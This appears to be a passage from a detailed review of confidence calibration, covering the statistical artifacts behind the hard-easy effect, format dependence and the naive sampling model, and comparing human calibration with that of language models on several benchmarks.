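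Juslin and colleagues estimated the slips in their data at about 14 percentage points (a variance of 0.02). By their calculation, slips of this size would by themselves produce an overconfidence score of 0.06 on a test where people answered 50% of the questions correctly, and −0.06 on a test where they answered all of them correctly.

### Regression when confidence is a noisy signal

Random slips also matter in the middle of the scale, depending on how a researcher sorts the answers. Imagine a judge who feels 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% sure, each equally often, and whose confidence matches how often she is right. When reporting, she adds or subtracts 10 points at random. All her 100% reports come from questions on which she felt 90% sure, so she is right on only 90% of them. Her 90% reports all come from questions on which she felt 80% sure, so she is right on 80%. At the other end, her 50% reports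 are right 60% of the time and her 60% reports 70% of the time.

A researcher who groups a judge's answers by reported confidence will conclude that the judge is overconfident when she is sure and underconfident when she isn't, even if her mean report is correct in every group when the same answers are grouped by her real chance of being right. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly related, cases chosen for extreme values of one will usually have less extreme values of the other.

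Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this idea to reconcile two seemingly contradictory bodies of research. Researchers who sorted judgments by objective probability generally found people too cautious, while those who sorted outcomes by stated confidence generally found people too sure. Erev and colleagues showed that adding random error to perfectly calibrated judgments can produce both patterns.

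This applies to whole tests as well as single answers. Suppose a judge's mean confidence and accuracy have the same spread across tests and a correlation of 0.8. On tests where accuracy is 10 points below the judge's average, confidence will typically be only 8 points below average, so the judge looks more overconfident than usual. On tests where accuracy is 10 points above average, confidence will typically be only 8 points above, so the judge looks less overconfident.

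Part of the imperfect correlation is measurement error, which would change if the judge took similar tests again. Another part may be stable, because people regularly feel surer about some topics than their knowledge warrants. Juslin and colleagues accept that this stable part is "a more genuine effect" but doubt that a bias in thinking best explains it.

Harvey objected that those who call overconfidence a regression effect use the word for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The dispute went on at least until 2000, when *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* criticized the work of Erev and colleagues. Harvey's objection is fair if the aim is to describe what people do, because a confidence report that contains a random slip is still the report that other people receive.

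### Counting the same luck twice

The simplest cause of the hard-easy effect involves no slips. The overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so a researcher who plots it against accuracy uses accuracy twice. If good luck raises a judge's accuracy by 5 points, it also lowers the overconfidence score by 5 points. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency.

Take a judge who has a 75% chance of being right on every question, always reports 75%, and takes many 50-question tests. She is perfectly calibrated. Her scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

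√(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) = 0.06.

On about one test in three, she will get 34 or fewer questions right, or 41 or more. Getting 34 right means an accuracy of 68% and an overconfidence score of 0.07, while getting 41 right means 82% and −0.07. If a researcher calls the low-scoring tests hard and the high-scoring ones easy, she will show a perfect hard-easy effect, with a crossover at 75%, even though all the tests were equally difficult.

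With 1,000 questions per test, the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 0.014, so her accuracy will usually be between 73.6% and 76.4%, and the illusion almost disappears.

Adding participants is a poor substitute for adding questions here, as it was with Tversky's 12 future events, because people who rely on the same cues miss the same questions.

### Merkle's formula

Merkle found a condition that covers all of these routes. Let d be the proportion of right answers on a test and f the mean confidence, so that the overconfidence score is f − d. A hard-easy effect over many tests means that f − d tends to fall as d rises, or in statistical terms that their covariance is negative. This covariance is what remains when one takes the variance of accuracy, var(d), away from the covariance of accuracy and confidence, cov(d, f). The latter is the correlation between the two multiplied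 by both of their standard deviations, and a variance is a standard deviation squared. Taking out the common factor gives

covariance of accuracy and overconfidence = sd(d) × [corr(d, f) × sd(f) − sd(d)],

where sd is the standard deviation from test to test and corr is the correlation. Unless every test has the same score, sd(d) is positive, so everything depends on the sign of the bracket. A correlation can't be greater than 1. The bracket is therefore negative whenever mean confidence varies less across tests than accuracy does. It can also be negative when confidence varies more, if the correlation is weak enough.

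This condition is easy to meet. In the 130 samples that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, mean confidence had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points among both the selected and the representative samples. The standard deviation of accuracy was larger, at 8 points among the selected samples and 7 among the representative ones, so both sets were bound to show the effect.

Even a judge who knows and reports the exact chance of being right on every question meets the condition. The judge's mean confidence on a test, f, equals the expected score, and the actual score is d = f + ε, where ε is luck. The overconfidence score is therefore f − d = −ε. Good luck raises the actual score, which makes the test seem easy and the judge look underconfident, and bad luck does the opposite.

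Merkle then asked how noisy a judge's reports would have to be for confidence to vary as much as accuracy. If the chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the noise would need a variance of 0.167, which means typical errors of 41 points on a 50-point scale. Estimates of the variance from real data are between 0.015 and 0.03. Even a variance of 0.167 wouldn't remove the effect in Merkle's model, because errors unrelated to accuracy add nothing to cov(d, f). The effect disappears only on tests where the judge is practically certain about every question, which nobody would use to study confidence.

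The size of the hard-easy effect is evidence of how good a judge is, though its presence is not. Merkle concludes that the effect is no evidence at all, but in Merkle's model the questions in every test come from the same pool, so tests differ in difficulty only by chance. Real tests also differ for other reasons, and a good judge's confidence will follow those differences.

Dividing the covariance by var(d) gives the slope of the line that relates the overconfidence score to accuracy:

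slope = corr(d, f) × sd(f) / sd(d) − 1.

The slope is 0 if mean confidence rises by one point for every point of accuracy, and −1 if mean confidence does not change with accuracy. The table gives the slopes for three imaginary judges, assuming that every question within a test has the same true chance of being answered correctly. Across tests, that chance has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 points.

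| Judge | Slope with 50-question tests | Slope with 1,000-question tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the true chance | −0.26 | −0.02 |
| Confidence moves half as far as the true chance | −0.63 | −0.51 |
| Always reports 75% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

All of the slopes are negative, so we can't distinguish these judges by whether they show the hard-easy effect, though with 1,000 questions we can distinguish them by its size. Longer tests remove the part of the effect that comes from luck, but the effect remains for a judge who doesn't notice that some tests are harder than others.

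### How much remains after correction

Juslin and colleagues tried to remove two of the statistical effects from 17 representative samples collected in their own laboratory. They corrected for slips at the ends of the scale using their estimate of how large the slips were. For linear dependency, they used a method that Klayman and colleagues published in 1999. It divides the questions in each sample into two sets and takes the accuracy from one set and the overconfidence score from the other, so that the same chance error doesn't affect both measures. Each set served once in each role, which produced 34 data points.

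| Correction | Slope (95% confidence interval) | Share of variation in overconfidence explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 ± 0.31 | 51% |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 ± 0.31 | 31% |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 ± 0.27 | 23% |
| Both | −0.20 ± 0.27 | 6% |

After both corrections, the line predicts an overconfidence score of only 0.03 on a test with 50% right answers and −0.06 on a test with 100%. Juslin and colleagues argue that this result, if correct, refutes Griffin and Tversky's theory of strength and weight. Klayman and colleagues had also found no significant hard-easy effect across eight topics after correcting for linear dependency.

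The corrected slope is too uncertain to support that argument. Its confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.07, so the true slope could be zero or three quarters as steep as the uncorrected one. The 34 points also come from only 17 groups of people, which probably makes the interval too narrow. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors may build up when one correction is applied on top of another.

Another problem with the correction for slips is that it assumes people's underlying feelings are calibrated and only their reports are noisy. Merkle cites an analysis suggesting that the estimates of this noise probably include some systematic bias. If so, subtracting the estimated noise also removes some of the bias the researchers were looking for.

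### Fixing the difficulty in advance

One can also avoid linear dependency by deciding which questions are hard before anyone answers them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did this in their 1980 study because they recognised that sorting questions by people's results exaggerates the effect. They used 500 questions that each compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami. They classed the 250 questions with the smallest ratios between the two numbers as hard, assuming that closer numbers are harder to compare. As they expected, people got fewer of the hard questions right (57.8%) than the easy ones (81.4%).

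Of the 35 people whose answers they analysed, 12 had no training, 15 had earlier received training in calibration, and 8 were experts who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. For each person, they calculated

sensitivity = (mean confidence on easy questions − mean confidence on hard questions) / (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard questions).

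A person has a sensitivity of 1 if their confidence rises and falls by the same amount as their accuracy. The average sensitivity was 0.37 for the untrained group, 0.30 for the trained group and 0.60 for the experts, and nobody reached 1. Subtracting 1 from a sensitivity gives a slope like those in the tables above, so the untrained group's slope was −0.63.

Slips at the ends of the scale may account for some of this. If they were as large as in the data of Juslin and colleagues, they would contribute about −0.22, leaving roughly −0.4 for the untrained group. The questions also weren't a random sample, since the researchers' secretaries picked them from almanacs, though they were told to avoid deceptive ones.

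*The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) tested visual judgments instead of quiz answers. Participants saw two short lines, one on each side of a central marker, and judged which was nearer to it or which was farther away. The experimenters set the difficulty by changing the ratio of the two distances. In a group of ten students, accuracy was 88.7% at the easiest ratio, 76.6% at the middle one and 58.9% at the hardest, while mean confidence was 81.0%, 77.9% and 75.8%. The overconfidence score, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, rose from −0.077 to 0.013 and then to 0.169, although confidence fell by only about 5 points.

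Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the group made nearly 1,300 judgments at each level of difficulty. Trick questions are unlikely too, since most answers were right even at the hardest level. The experimenters left out judgments on which people thought they had probably made a mistake, but these were only 6.6% of the total. A second group of ten learned after every judgment whether it had been right. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but the hard-easy effect remained. As the judgments got harder, confidence fell by 5 points while accuracy fell by 28.

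The two studies are better evidence of insensitivity than a slope computed from people's test scores, but they don't show what causes it. Merkle points out that "insensitivity to difficulty" mostly restates the finding that confidence varies too little, and that an explanation would have to describe how people make judgments.

### Whether insensitivity harms someone who relies on the judge

Suppose half of the questions a judge answers are hard, with a 60% chance of a right answer, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. The judge reports 75% confidence every time. The judge is perfectly calibrated across all the questions together, but overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones and underconfident by 15 on the easy ones.

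For someone who can't tell the two kinds apart, 75% is the right confidence for each answer. But it doesn't help them decide which answers to check, and the judge's Brier score is 0.1875, worse than the 0.165 of a judge who said 60% and 90%.

The harm is greater when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. People often answer easy questions themselves and ask for advice only on the hard ones. The adviser who always says 75% will then be right 60% of the time, and a good record over all questions will make the advice seem more reliable than it is. A user who knows the questions are hard can correct for this by keeping a separate record of the adviser's accuracy on hard ones.

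In their review, Juslin and colleagues also sorted the samples by mean confidence instead of accuracy. This is closer to the position of a user, who sees the confidence but doesn't yet know the accuracy. Sorted this way, the samples no longer showed the hard-easy pattern. In the representative samples, overconfidence scores were scattered around zero whether mean confidence was high or low, while in the selected samples they were too high by about the same amount throughout. So on ordinary questions, a user who trusted the average confidence would not have been far off.

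Judges are not always at fault for being insensitive to difficulty, because often they can't see it. Someone who has never heard of either of two cities can't know whether one is slightly larger than the other or ten times as large. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that when people, including experts, gave 50% confidence on the easy questions, they were right about 60% of the time. They suggest that difficulty isn't a separate piece of information that people can add to their feeling of uncertainty. To use it, a person would have to think something like "I'm fairly sure, but this looks like a hard question, so I should lower my number". Neither researcher was aware of doing this, although both were more sensitive to difficulty than the average expert.

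This excuse doesn't cover every case. In another experiment by Baranski and Petrusic, five people had to make the line judgments in under 0.45 seconds, while five others were told only to be accurate. The rushed group surely knew it was being rushed. It was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the other group, but its mean confidence of 81.5% was not significantly lower than the other group's 86.2%. With five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Earlier studies that varied the time pressure within a single session did find lower confidence under pressure, and one explanation is that people adjust their use of the confidence scale to the conditions they are working in. If so, an 80% from a hurried judge and an 80% from an unhurried one would correspond to different chances of being right.

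### Controls needed before the effect counts as evidence about a judge

Researchers have to measure difficulty using something other than the answers being scored, such as a property of the questions, other people's results, or the judge's own results on a separate set of questions. Otherwise, even a long test can give misleading results. In the worst case, a researcher sorts 1,000 questions by whether the judge got them right, and then almost any judge will look underconfident on the "easy" questions and overconfident on the "hard" ones.

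Using other people's results to sort questions by difficulty introduces a selection problem, because the questions most people get wrong include the misleading ones, as Gigerenzer and colleagues argued. In the review by Juslin and colleagues, the slope was steeper for selected samples (−0.72) than for representative ones (−0.53). A fair test would therefore use a representative sample, such as random pairs of cities, and sort the questions by a property like the ratio of the cities' sizes.

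Two tests are too few to establish or rule out the hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues found four cases in earlier studies where people were more overconfident on the easier of two tests, and Merkle replies that we should expect occasional reversals like these even when the overall trend is clear. Short tests are also unreliable. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a judge who says 80% when the right figure is 70%, and 20% when it is 35%. In their preliminary results, this judge had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test.

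Judges should also be compared over a range of difficulty. In the 1980 study, the trained group had the best calibration over all 500 questions. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also estimated each group's crossover, the percentage of right answers at which it would be neither over- nor underconfident. This was 78% for the untrained group, 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts. The trained group got 67% right, close to its crossover, so its good calibration may simply be due to the difficulty of the test. The same doubt applies to an experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, in which people judged whether samples of handwriting were European or American. People who had studied labelled examples were right 71% of the time and were much better calibrated than those who had studied unlabelled ones, who were right 51% of the time. The group with labelled examples may have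 learned something about their own uncertainty, or their accuracy may just have moved closer to the crossover.

The last control is to compare the slope with the one an unbiased judge would produce on tests of the same length and spread of difficulty, with equally noisy reports. This applies to language models as much as to people. Under the assumptions of the table of imaginary judges, a perfect judge would produce a slope of −0.26 on 50-question tests, but the same slope on 1,000-question tests would mean that the judge's confidence reflects only about three quarters of the real differences in difficulty.

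## Format dependence: the same knowledge, different calibration

A person's calibration also depends on how a researcher asks the question. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses the population of Burma as an example. A researcher could ask people whether it is above or below 10 million and how confident they are in their answer, from 50 to 100%. She could instead ask them how likely the statement "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants" is to be true, from 0 to 100%. Or she could ask for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true figure.

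Most people do not look well calibrated on all three questions, although someone who had well-calibrated beliefs and reported them without error would. In earlier data that Hansson and colleagues reproduce, the overconfidence score was close to zero for choices, slightly above zero for single statements and very high for ranges. Psychologists call this format dependence. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson reported it in 1999, as did Klayman and colleagues in *Overconfidence*.

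Moore and Healy, citing Klayman and colleagues among others, report that people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time, an overconfidence score above 0.40. Even when people are asked for ranges they are 100% sure of, often only about 40% of those ranges contain the answer. By comparison, the average overconfidence score for selected two-answer questions in the review by Juslin and colleagues was 0.09.

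### Two scales for rating an answer

Random errors in reporting confidence could explain the small difference between rating a choice and rating a single statement. Suppose someone feels 55% sure that a statement is true, and statements like it are true 55% of the time. When she reports her confidence, she adds or subtracts 10 points at random.

On the scale from 0 to 100%, she reports 65% or 45% equally often. Reporting 45% for "true" amounts to reporting 55% for "false", so her mean confidence is 60%. But she picks "false" half the time, which lowers her accuracy to 50% and makes her overconfidence score 0.10. If she instead chooses "true" first and then rates her choice, a slip can't change her answer, so she is right 55% of the time. She reports either 65% or 50%, the lowest rating this scale allows. Her mean confidence is 57.5%, and her overconfidence score is 0.025.

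The scale from 50 to 100% might cause overconfidence in another way, because people can't use it to report that their answer is probably wrong. They might believe this if they expect trick questions or think of a strong objection after choosing. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. After choosing an answer, 47 of the 97 students could rate it anywhere from 0 to 100%, while the others had the usual scale. The instructions told students who came to prefer the other answer to keep their choice and give it less than 50%.

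| Overconfidence score | Scale from 50 to 100% | Scale from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (selected) | 0.164 | 0.144 |
| City pairs (representative) | 0.018 | 0.037 |

The wider scale made no clear difference. The score was slightly lower on one set and slightly higher on the other, both within the range of chance. The students rarely used the lower half of the scale. Twenty-two of the 47 never did, and only 1.1% of all ratings fell below 50%, about half of them from one student. Given the standard errors, the experiment could have missed a reduction of up to about 6 points on the selected questions, but even that would leave most of the overconfidence. Ronis and Yates had found the same result in 1987, although their participants used the lower half more often.

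The experiment compared one numerical scale with another, so, as Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledge, it can't rule out that people feel confidence in words such as "very likely" and distort it whenever they have to give a number. But such a distortion wouldn't explain why people do so much worse with ranges than with ratings, because both require numbers.

### Three remembered countries

In *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed an explanation called the naive sampling model. They assumed that people accurately describe the few cases they can remember, but naively treat those cases as if they were the whole population.

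Someone who doesn't know the population of Burma first recalls a fact about it, such as that it is in Asia. This gives her a reference class, the other Asian countries, and she recalls a few whose populations she knows. She then bases her answer directly on these few numbers. To give a range, she uses their spread. To estimate the probability that a given range contains Burma's population, she uses the share of the numbers that fall inside it.

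Suppose that she remembers three Asian countries, with 25, 50 and 70 million inhabitants, and has to give a range certain to contain the population of Burma. She answers "25 to 70 million". If all she knows about Burma is that it is in Asia, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in population among the four countries. It falls outside her range if it ranks first or fourth, so her "100%" range has a 50% chance of being right.

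With n remembered countries, the same reasoning gives

chance that the range contains the answer = 1 − 2/(n + 1).

A range based on four remembered countries has a 60% chance of being right, and one based on seven has a 75% chance. A person would need to remember 19 countries to reach 90%. Hansson and colleagues simulated the model on a computer with United Nations figures for 188 countries and found that ranges based on three countries were right about half the time.

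These ranges miss the answer too often for two reasons. A small sample usually leaves out the very large and very small countries, so the range is too narrow. The sample may also consist mostly of large countries or mostly of small ones, which puts the range in the wrong place. Hansson and colleagues separate the two effects for someone who remembers four countries and gives a 50% range. If the range is centred correctly, it contains the answer 39% of the time. Errors in the centre reduce this to 34%.

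Now suppose a second person must estimate the probability that Burma has between 25 and 70 million inhabitants. He recalls three countries of his own and counts how many fall in that range. His answer can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so it will often be far off. Over many such questions, though, his errors nearly cancel out, because each country he recalls is about as likely as Burma to fall inside the range. His answers will be slightly too high on average, since he may recall one of the countries the first person used, which always fall inside the range. On a continent with 50 other countries, this would raise his average answer from 50% to 53%.

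The same memory, used in the same way, produces extreme overconfidence in one format and almost none in the other. This happens because the share of a random sample with some property equals the population's share on average, but the spread of a small sample is on average smaller than the population's.

People who give narrow ranges know roughly how many countries they have thought of, so failing to widen their ranges accordingly is an error. It resembles the neglect of weight that Griffin and Tversky described, in which people take too little account of sample size. Hansson and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that these people simply know too little and don't process information in a biased way.

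### Students who rated other students' ranges

Earlier comparisons of ranges and ratings had a weakness, because the ratings were about one side of a number, such as whether Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants, while the ranges had two ends. Hansson and colleagues removed this difference by using the same ranges in both formats. Twenty students each produced 120 ranges for the populations of randomly drawn countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50, 75 and 100%). Twenty other students saw those ranges and rated the probability that each contained the true population. They then produced their own ranges for the same countries.

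The students who rated ranges had an overconfidence score of about 0.1, and those who produced ranges were significantly more overconfident. When the raters later produced their own ranges, they became about as overconfident as the students who had produced ranges from the start. This rules out the explanation that the raters knew more about geography or were more cautious. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two further experiments in which rating ranges instead of producing them almost eliminated overconfidence.

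The model predicted a score near zero for the raters, not 0.1. Hansson and colleagues suggest that students in both groups tended to think of the same countries. In the extreme case, a rater would recall exactly the countries the first student had used. All of them would fall inside the "certain" range, so the rater would also be certain. If so, people who rate a range they have just produced may gain little, because they still have the same cases in mind. Hansson and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants a banker's forecast of interest rates name a range and ask how likely it is, instead of asking the banker for a range.

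Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) report four experiments in which people sometimes guessed a value that they had shown they knew was the least likely. This could happen if people relied on a few remembered cases and recalled a rare one, but not if they used a complete picture of how common each value is. Computer models in which people draw a small sample when they need to answer, limited by short-term memory, fit the results better than models in which they use a stored summary of many cases.

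The naive sampling model probably isn't the whole explanation. By the formula above, people whose 100% ranges contain the true value 40% of the time would be remembering only two or three cases. That is very few, and it seems more likely that some of the numbers they remember are also wrong, which neither the formula nor the simulation allows for.

Another finding doesn't fit the simplest version of the model. Suppose you are 90% sure that a number is above one bound and 90% sure that it is below another. That leaves a 10% chance of error on each side, so the two bounds form an 80% range. Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave the two 90% bounds separately. Someone who used one remembered sample for both tasks would give the same numbers each time. *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment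 accuracy* (2020) describes their explanation that making two estimates leads people to consider more evidence. Soll and Klayman also found that the overconfidence came mainly from ranges that were too narrow on the whole, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, and partly from people varying too much in how wide they made them.

People may not mean "90%" literally. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, cites a study in which people gave 90% ranges and then estimated how many of them were right. The average estimate was 6 out of 10. The essay concludes that people misunderstand the request for a 90% range and are about 60% confident in the ranges they give. But the gap between 90% and 60% also resembles the confidence-frequency effect, in which people expect fewer right answers than their own confidence ratings imply, so it may have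 more to do with how people estimate scores than with what they mean by "90%". Even if the essay is right, misunderstanding can explain only part of the overconfidence, because usually fewer than 60% of such ranges are right.

### Language models asked in different ways

Language models' confidence also depends on the format. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave multiple-choice questions to three models from 2024. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, which makes nine sets. The researchers asked for confidence in several ways, including these four:

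- The model answers a question and states its confidence in the answer.
- The model lists its best few guesses with a probability for each.
- The model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right.
- The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. It answers them in a separate prompt.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the nine sets.

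| Model | Answer and confidence | Several guesses | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Xu and colleagues swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so they report that estimating without answering reduced GPT-4o's ECE by 58.4%, which is the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o's ECE fell by 43%, from 0.232 to 0.132.

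When the model estimates without answering, it gives one estimate for ten questions and doesn't answer them first. Both differ from the ordinary method, and the column for ten answers followed by an estimate helps separate their effects. For Llama and Claude, switching to an estimate for ten questions made little difference or made things worse, and the improvement came from not answering first. For GPT-4o, each change accounted for about half of the improvement. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, so the model falls back on a standard high number.

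But much of the improvement could simply come from lower confidence on all questions. That improves calibration on hard questions, where the models were overconfident, and worsens it on easy ones. On expert-level chemistry, estimating without answering reduced Llama's ECE from 0.51 to 0.22. On college biology, where Llama was right 90% of the time, it raised the ECE from 0.014 to 0.171. Some of that error must be underconfidence, because a model with 90% accuracy can't be overconfident by more than 10 points on average. Only GPT-4o's confidence became noticeably more sensitive to difficulty.

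With a single estimate for ten questions, a user also can't tell which answers to doubt. Asking for several guesses avoids this problem and gave nearly as good calibration for Llama and Claude. It may help because it makes the model consider alternatives, as Sieck and colleagues' students had to when they rated each answer separately and became less confident.

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that different measures of a model's confidence can contradict each other. On 250 questions about whether an argument was logically valid, GPT-4o stated 100% confidence in every answer, although it was right on no more than about 70%. When asked to think again carefully, it changed 18% of its answers, while the older GPT-4 changed 83%. Changing an answer is an imperfect sign of low confidence, because a model may take the request as a hint that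 it was wrong, and the tendency to change depended on how the request was phrased.

Pawitan and Holmes also asked the models for fair betting odds on 187 questions about cause and effect. GPT-4 Turbo gave at least 95% confidence for 78% of its answers but never offered better than even odds. Taken literally, those odds imply that none of its answers was more likely right than wrong. Mistral Large 2 almost always offered better than even odds. Pawitan and Holmes note that the models interpreted the word "odds" differently, so the disagreement may come partly from how they read the question, as with people and their 90% ranges. They conclude that the models have no coherent internal sense of confidence. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the models' answers don't express one consistently, since a model could have a usable signal and still report it badly.

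### Multiples of five

People tend to round their confidence, and so do many models. Michael and colleagues counted how often models gave a multiple of 5% when stating their confidence in guesses about people's age at death. Chat models did so 91.4% of the time, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so 61.1% of the time. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%, so the rounding appears when the model puts its confidence into words.

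Reasoning models varied widely around their average. Claude Sonnet 4 gave multiples of 5% in 98.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 18.0%. About a fifth of all whole percentages are multiples of 5, so Gemini's figure is roughly the rate expected from a model that didn't round.

Rounding does little damage by itself, although Michael and colleagues call it a key flaw in asking models for their confidence. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes the stated confidence by at most 2.5 percentage points. For a calibrated judge, that adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the expected Brier score. Rounding also doesn't reliably indicate poor calibration. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave multiples of 5% in 90.1% of cases and had an ECE of 0.040, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 48.9% of cases and had an ECE of 0.098. Rounding would matter more if a model used only two or three numbers, such as 85, 90 and 95%, because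 many answers of different quality would get the same confidence.

### Whether people and models share the causes

Rounding is the clearest candidate for a habit that models learned from people. Michael and colleagues attribute it to imitation, which is plausible because human writing is full of round percentages. But Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a model trained on human text needn't keep the habit.

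The other format effects look less alike in humans and models. GPT-4o showed something like the confidence-frequency effect, because its calibration improved when it gave one estimate for ten questions. Claude 3 Sonnet instead became more overconfident, and its ECE on expert-level physics, for instance, rose from 0.56 to 0.65. The naive sampling model also doesn't explain why confidence should improve when the judge doesn't answer first, the change that had the largest effect on two of Xu and colleagues' three models.

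A closer comparison would repeat the students' range experiment with a model, asking it for 90% ranges and then having it rate the same ranges in new conversations, where it can't see that it produced them. The task that Michael and colleagues used is close to the second step, because the researchers set the width of each range and the model chose only its centre. The reasoning models' mean confidence was 53.5%, close to the actual chance of 54.2%. The chat models were overconfident, with a mean confidence of 66.5% when the actual chance was 52.8%. Since none of the models had to choose a width, these results can't show whether they would do worse when producing ranges.

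Even if a model did much worse with ranges, the cause might not be the same as in people. Nothing obviously limits a language model to three or four remembered countries. It might instead have learned to give narrow ranges from human writing, where ranges are usually narrow.

### Choosing which human confidence to match

A developer who wants an AI system to match human confidence has to choose which response format to match. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a blood cell is a blast, the choice may not matter much, because people's calibration is similar whether they rate a choice or a statement. For quantities, such as a population or next year's interest rate, it matters a great deal. A system with the same knowledge as people could match human confidence by copying the ranges they produce, but its 90% ranges would then contain the true value less than half of the time. It could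 also match human confidence by copying people's ratings of those ranges, and it would then be overconfident by only about 10 points.

A system that matched people in both formats would contradict itself. In the example with three remembered countries, it would say that Burma certainly has between 25 and 70 million inhabitants. If asked separately how likely that range was to contain the true population, it would answer about 53% on average.

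If the naive sampling model is right, the handful of countries a person remembers stays the same across formats, but the person forms a probability only when asked for one. There would then be no true level of confidence for some formats to distort. Being closer to the truth is a sensible reason to copy ratings, but anyone who gives that reason is using accuracy to choose between human judgments, and so is no longer treating human confidence as the standard.

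## Whether language models show the human patterns

Like people, most language models tested have been overconfident, and more so on hard questions than on easy ones. But the best models of early 2026 came close to good calibration on at least one test. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 new four-option questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from famous books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each. The table shows results for the volunteer and six of the models.

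| Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.09 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.117 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.34 |

Someone who guessed every answer and reported 25% confidence each time would have a Brier score of about 0.19, and five of the 15 models did worse. Four of those five date from 2025. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came out in 2026, so newer models aren't always better calibrated.

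The judges at the top of the table are hard to distinguish from perfectly calibrated ones. On a test this short, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated judge an ECE of about 0.05, assuming the answers fell evenly into five groups with confidences between 25% and 98%. The volunteer is only one person and may be better calibrated than most.

Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories. The best models were also underconfident about the unknowable facts, where the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence. They tended to report 25% confidence but picked the right option much more often than that, perhaps because the wrong options were less plausible than intended.

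*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports progress. It tested how well models' stated confidence matched their judgments of whether a text was faithful to its source. With prompts the researchers designed, newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models did better than the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The same models look far worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In figures from February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% and 46 points. At Gemini's accuracy, a model that always claimed certainty would have an error of 54 points, only slightly worse than Gemini's. Scale Labs, which publishes the ranking, averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. This difference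 in method can't explain the contrast, because an error of 46 points on this measure implies an ECE of at least 0.46², or 0.21.

The same model can appear almost perfectly calibrated or very poorly calibrated depending on the questions, as the students in Konstanz did when they switched between city pairs and general knowledge.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan before they saw the results. The table gives averages over all the models.

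| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% | −0.05 |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −0.12 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no trivia | 82% | 92% | 0.10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | 0.25 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | 0.07 |
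| HaluEval | Rating a ready-made answer | 52% | 69% | 0.17 |

Michael and colleagues report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Pooling the results for the individual models gives about 81% and 72% instead, but confidence exceeds accuracy by 9 points either way.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Chance can't explain this pattern, because even on the smallest set it would typically change a model's accuracy by only about 5 points. But the scores at the two ends of the table need separate explanations.

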